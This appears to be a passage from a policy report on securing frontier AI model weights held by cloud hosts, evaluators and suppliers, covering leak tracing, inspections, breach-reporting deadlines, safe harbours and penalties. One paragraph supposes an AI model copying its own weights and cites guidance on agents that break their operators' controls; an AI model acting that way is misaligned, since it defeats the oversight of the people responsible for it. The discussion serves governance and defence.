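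A serial number helps an honest holder keep count of copies, but a thief can remove it by renaming the file. To trace a leak, the developer could make different tiny changes to the weights in each copy and keep a record of them. A thief might obscure these changes by rounding the weights or retraining the model, so the method would catch careless thieves more reliably than expert ones.

Destruction is harder to verify for weights than for paper. The US rule on Safeguards Information accepts shredded documents as destroyed if the pieces are no wider than a quarter of an inch and thoroughly mixed, which an inspector can check by looking. Inspecting a server cannot confirm that no other copy of the weights exists, but the inspector can at least compare the register with storage logs and backup schedules. The officer's signature also gives the regulator a clear violation to act on if a supposedly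 destroyed copy turns up.

The rules for model access follow RUSI's recommendations, as summarised by Smart Thinking, that evaluators have access for a limited time and receive only the data they need. Logs of every session would also contain an evaluator's private test questions. To protect these questions, Larkfield could encrypt the full record and open it only when its security staff and the evaluator agreed, or when the regulator ordered it after a suspected breach. Its staff would still see who logged in, when, and how many requests they sent.

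Information can leak without anyone copying a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect the methods that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Experts consulted for the study thought even weak attackers could readily exploit human contact and careless procedures. For example, an engineer might reveal a method in a conference talk or over dinner. The paper's main remedy is to divide the information so that few people know the whole method. Larkfield could do this by giving its labelling firm instructions for one task without explaining how the results fit into training.

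Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also define five security levels for such methods. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal data classification, insider-threat programmes and supplier checks. The highest levels can include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, which would be excessive for a translator who holds one memo. The second level seems about right for most holders of documents, and the third for a contractor that learns a complete training method. A developer can reasonably protect its weights at a higher level than its methods.

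### How earlier compliance regimes failed

These rules only help if holders follow them. Mitch and colleagues studied how US regulators and industry bodies had tried to make companies adopt security standards. Their report counts seven regimes, although its overview lists eight: nuclear power, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, classified contracts, unclassified defence information and federal cloud services. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, few of whom worked at AI developers at the time.

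The study could not determine which regime prevented the most breaches because there was little public data on how secure the regulated companies were. It provides better evidence of what makes companies comply. Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime needs a capable organisation in charge, suitable requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement.

Some oversight bodies lacked legal power or staff. NERC, an industry body, wrote voluntary standards for the electricity grid, and some companies did not fully follow them. Congress made penalties possible in 2005. In health care, the number of federal investigators overseeing more than a million organisations fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose. FedRAMP was so slow to approve cloud companies that some agencies used unapproved ones. If an AI regulator had too few staff, developers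 might do the same, especially if they were short of computing power.

Requirements can also go out of date. The Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants no longer found it relevant. Detailed rules are easier to check but encourage companies to comply superficially. Flexible rules let companies choose their own methods, but small health care providers struggled to write the risk assessments such rules depend on. For model weights, a regulator could require a few basics, such as encryption and personal accounts, and let large hosts propose how to meet the other requirements.

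The health department at first relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves, and found widespread failures when it began auditing a sample. The Defense Department had a similar experience before it created CMMC certification. Outside checks can fail too. Researchers found that some tools used to scan payment systems missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

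Regulators seldom used their harshest penalties and usually made the company fix the fault by a deadline instead. They could also withdraw a licence or contract, or publicise the company's failure. Publicity probably matters more to a hospital than to a labelling firm the public has never heard of, although the firm's few customers would notice. Enforcement can also end, as it did for chemical plants when Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in 2023.

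Mitch and colleagues then used expert judgement to rate four approaches to securing AI developers. The first three columns below give their ratings, and the last column shows how each approach would apply to outside holders.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry | Outside holders it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | High | Any that Congress includes |
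| Conditions for selling AI to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium | Those involved in models the government buys |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low | Suppliers whose customers insist on it |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Low | Those that volunteer |

Federal purchasing rules could start without a new law and would quickly cover the biggest cloud providers, since those companies already sell to the government. But the rules would not protect a model that no agency used. Industry certification is more promising for small vendors than its rating suggests. There are so few frontier developers that if most of them refused to hire uncertified firms, a labelling firm would have little choice but to get certified. Mandatory standards are more suitable for cloud hosts, which have enough bargaining power to resist their customers' demands.

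### Who would inspect a third party

The FRONTIER Act would not give anyone the right to inspect a host. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires only the developer to give access to compliance auditors and independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO could ask Larkfield how Cloud B protected the weights, but it could enter Cloud B's data centre only if Larkfield's contract allowed it or Cloud B agreed.

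Congress could extend the IVOs' powers to cover hosts. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long promoted such verification, argues that competing private firms can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite rules, and that the government can revoke a firm's licence if its work is inadequate. This argument is stronger for testing models than for guarding weights. People may find out quickly if an IVO approves a model that then helps with an attack, but the theft of weights can stay secret for years, so a lax inspector could keep its licence and win customers by being cheap and undemanding.

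Government inspectors would be a better choice for companies with readable weights or control over the systems that protect them. If there were 50 such holders and four inspectors spent two weeks a year at each, the visits would take 400 inspector-weeks. If preparation and reports took as long again, and each inspector worked 45 weeks a year, the regulator would need about 18 inspectors, or one for roughly every three holders. The health department, at its low point, had one investigator for more than 16,000 organisations. The regulator would still find it hard to hire 18 people with the right skills on government salaries.

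An inspector at Cloud B should check how it protects the weights in practice as well as read its security policy. She could choose ten people from the access logs and ask why each needed the weights, look for copies missing from the register, and try to send a large dummy file out of the building. The nuclear regulator uses incident reports and performance data to decide which plants need closer attention, and an AI regulator could do the same. For companies with only model access, it could check a sample each year and leave routine supervision to the developers. Holders of documents would need a visit only after a complaint or a leak.

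One certificate could cover Cloud B's guards, staff checks and server maintenance for many developers, because these are the same for all its customers. Each developer's decisions about keys and accounts would still need a separate review. If a complete review took 40 inspector-days and 30 of them covered the common parts, reviewing five developers would take 80 inspector-days with a shared certificate and 200 without one.

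A shared certificate also spreads mistakes, because every developer relies on the same inspection. The certificate should therefore list the sites and systems the inspectors examined, the faults they found and its expiry date. A certificate for Cloud B's data centre in Virginia should not cover one in Dublin that the inspectors have not visited. If the regulator suspends a certificate, it should send notice that day to every developer that uses the host.

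### When the regulator hears about a breach

The FRONTIER Act would make any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights a "critical safety incident", even if nobody was hurt. The developer would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering the incident.

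California's SB 53 is much narrower. Unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the developer then has 15 days to report it. A theft might therefore go unreported until someone used the model to hurt people. An early draft of the federal legislation also allowed 15 days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

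Under both laws, the deadline runs from when the *developer* knows of the breach. Suppose Larkfield's sign-in supplier discovers on day 0 that an intruder has used its system to copy weights. The supplier is afraid of losing its customer and says nothing until day 20.

| Reporting rule | Latest day for the regulator to hear |
|---|---|
| SB 53, if nobody is hurt | No report due |
| Developer has 15 days | Day 35 |
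| Developer has 72 hours, as in the FRONTIER Act | Day 23 |
| Supplier has 72 hours to tell the regulator directly | Day 3 |

A contract requiring the supplier to tell Larkfield within 24 hours would bring the Act's deadline forward to day 4. A direct legal duty would hardly be faster, but it would put pressure on a supplier willing to break its contract to hide a mistake.

Under HIPAA, the health privacy law, a supplier has up to 60 days to tell the hospital about a breach, and the hospital then has up to 60 more to tell patients. But if the supplier is legally the hospital's agent, the hospital's 60 days start when the supplier discovers the breach. A court could read the FRONTIER Act the same way, but the Act's text does not specify this, and many of Larkfield's suppliers are probably independent contractors.

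With faster reporting, the regulator could warn other developers that used the same supplier, and investigators could save logs before a system overwrote them. Hearing about a breach 20 days earlier could make a large difference if the intruder was still moving from one of the supplier's customers to the next. Faster reporting would rarely help recover the weights, since a thief with a good connection can copy them in hours.

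A vendor could already choose to report in confidence under the Act, as any member of the public can. Officials must review reports from developers, but they can choose whether to review those from the public, so they could leave a vendor's first-hand report of a theft unreviewed.

The Act's definition also omits some serious breaches. People reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, but no one has reported that they had access to its weights, so their use would probably not have been a critical safety incident. A leaked security plan would not be one either. A rule for third parties should require a report within 72 hours for unauthorised use of a restricted model and for the loss of any document that would help someone reach the weights. It could allow 15 days for reporting the loss of other documents.

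Sometimes the intruder may be an AI system. In October, the US standards institute NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on AI agents that break their operators' controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance covers significant actions nobody instructed the agent to take. If an outsider tricked the agent with hidden instructions, the incident counts as an ordinary cyberattack. An evaluator that finds a model has copied its own weights may not know within 72 hours whether the model was tricked or acted without instruction. The FRONTIER Act's definition avoids this problem because it does not depend on who took the weights.

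The guidance also asks companies to share near-misses voluntarily and to preserve the weights and test systems that investigators may need, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A binding rule should require holders to preserve this evidence, particularly evaluation firms that normally delete a test environment after each run.

### False alarms and safe harbours

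Strict reporting duties can produce too many reports. Suppose each of 50 holders investigates 60 alerts a year on systems connected to weights. Of these 3,000 alerts, 30 give good reason to believe that someone gained unauthorised access, and one is a theft. If frightened holders reported all 3,000, the regulator would get about 12 every working day. Reviewing them at four hours each would occupy nearly seven full-time staff, who might overlook the theft.

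The FRONTIER Act's "reasonable belief" test would exclude most of these alerts. But "unauthorized access" could cover an engineer who opened a folder a day after her permission expired. The regulator should let holders record such minor cases in a monthly log, provided nobody copied anything and the holder knows who was responsible. For serious cases, the first report should require only a few facts, such as which model is affected and whether the intruder still has access. The holder could send the details later, without a penalty for honest mistakes in the first report.

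Companies may also report too little because they fear that their reports will be used as evidence against them. A safe harbour reduces this fear by protecting those who report promptly. Under the Defense Department's rules, a reported incident does not by itself show that a contractor's security was inadequate. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

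The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives has no such protection for those who report theft of weights. Officials must limit access to incident reports, but the Act expressly exempts only IVOs' assessments and related materials from public-records requests. Other exemptions might cover incident reports, but a vendor worried about disclosure would want an explicit one.

A sensible safe harbour would stop the regulator from using a prompt report as evidence of negligence. The regulator could still penalise negligence that inspectors proved from other evidence, and the safe harbour would not protect anyone who knowingly broke the rules. The law should also override any confidentiality clause that stops a vendor from reporting to the regulator. Developers might object that a vendor could report before the developer could check the facts. Requiring the vendor to notify the developer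 and the regulator at the same time would partly meet that objection.

Some hosts may ask for a broader safe harbour that protects any company with a valid certificate. That would reward companies for passing inspections rather than for staying secure between them. Since 2021, US health regulators setting a penalty have had to consider whether the organisation had followed recognised security practices for the previous year. The prospect of a smaller fine encourages good practice without promising immunity.

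### Dividing the blame

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would owe the penalties for late reporting, up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. If Larkfield reported the theft on day 30, a week late, it could owe up to $7 million, while the supplier that had kept quiet for 20 days would owe nothing under the Act.

The Act could penalise a third party in one situation. If the Commerce Secretary ordered Larkfield to suspend a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped Larkfield break it. A host that kept the model running could owe up to $10 million a day. This power is meant for dangerous models and would not let the regulator punish the host for careless storage.

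Penalties need to vary with the size of the third party. A fine of $1 million a day might worry a cloud company after a week or two, but one day of it would be more than twice what Fenwick, the ten-person evaluator, earns from its Larkfield contract. Even at $10,000 a day, a 20-day delay would cost Fenwick $200,000, which is severe.

When several companies fail, the regulator should judge each by the task it was responsible for. GAO has made a similar point about federal cloud services, where risks arise if either the agency or the provider neglects its controls. Suppose the sign-in supplier let the intruder create an account, Larkfield had not required a second approval, and Cloud B had switched off its alarm for large transfers. Any of the three safeguards might have stopped the theft, so each company could argue that another was the cause. The regulator could fine each company for its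 own failure without settling that argument, and fine the supplier separately for its silence.

Victims or investors who sued for damages would still need a court to decide how much each company had contributed. Most of the evidence would be in logs, many of them held by Cloud B. If Cloud B had deleted logs that the law required it to keep, the court or regulator should be able to presume that those logs would have shown a failure by Cloud B. A company that had followed every rule and lost the weights through a flaw nobody knew about should not pay a fine, but it should have to report what happened so that other holders could fix the same flaw.
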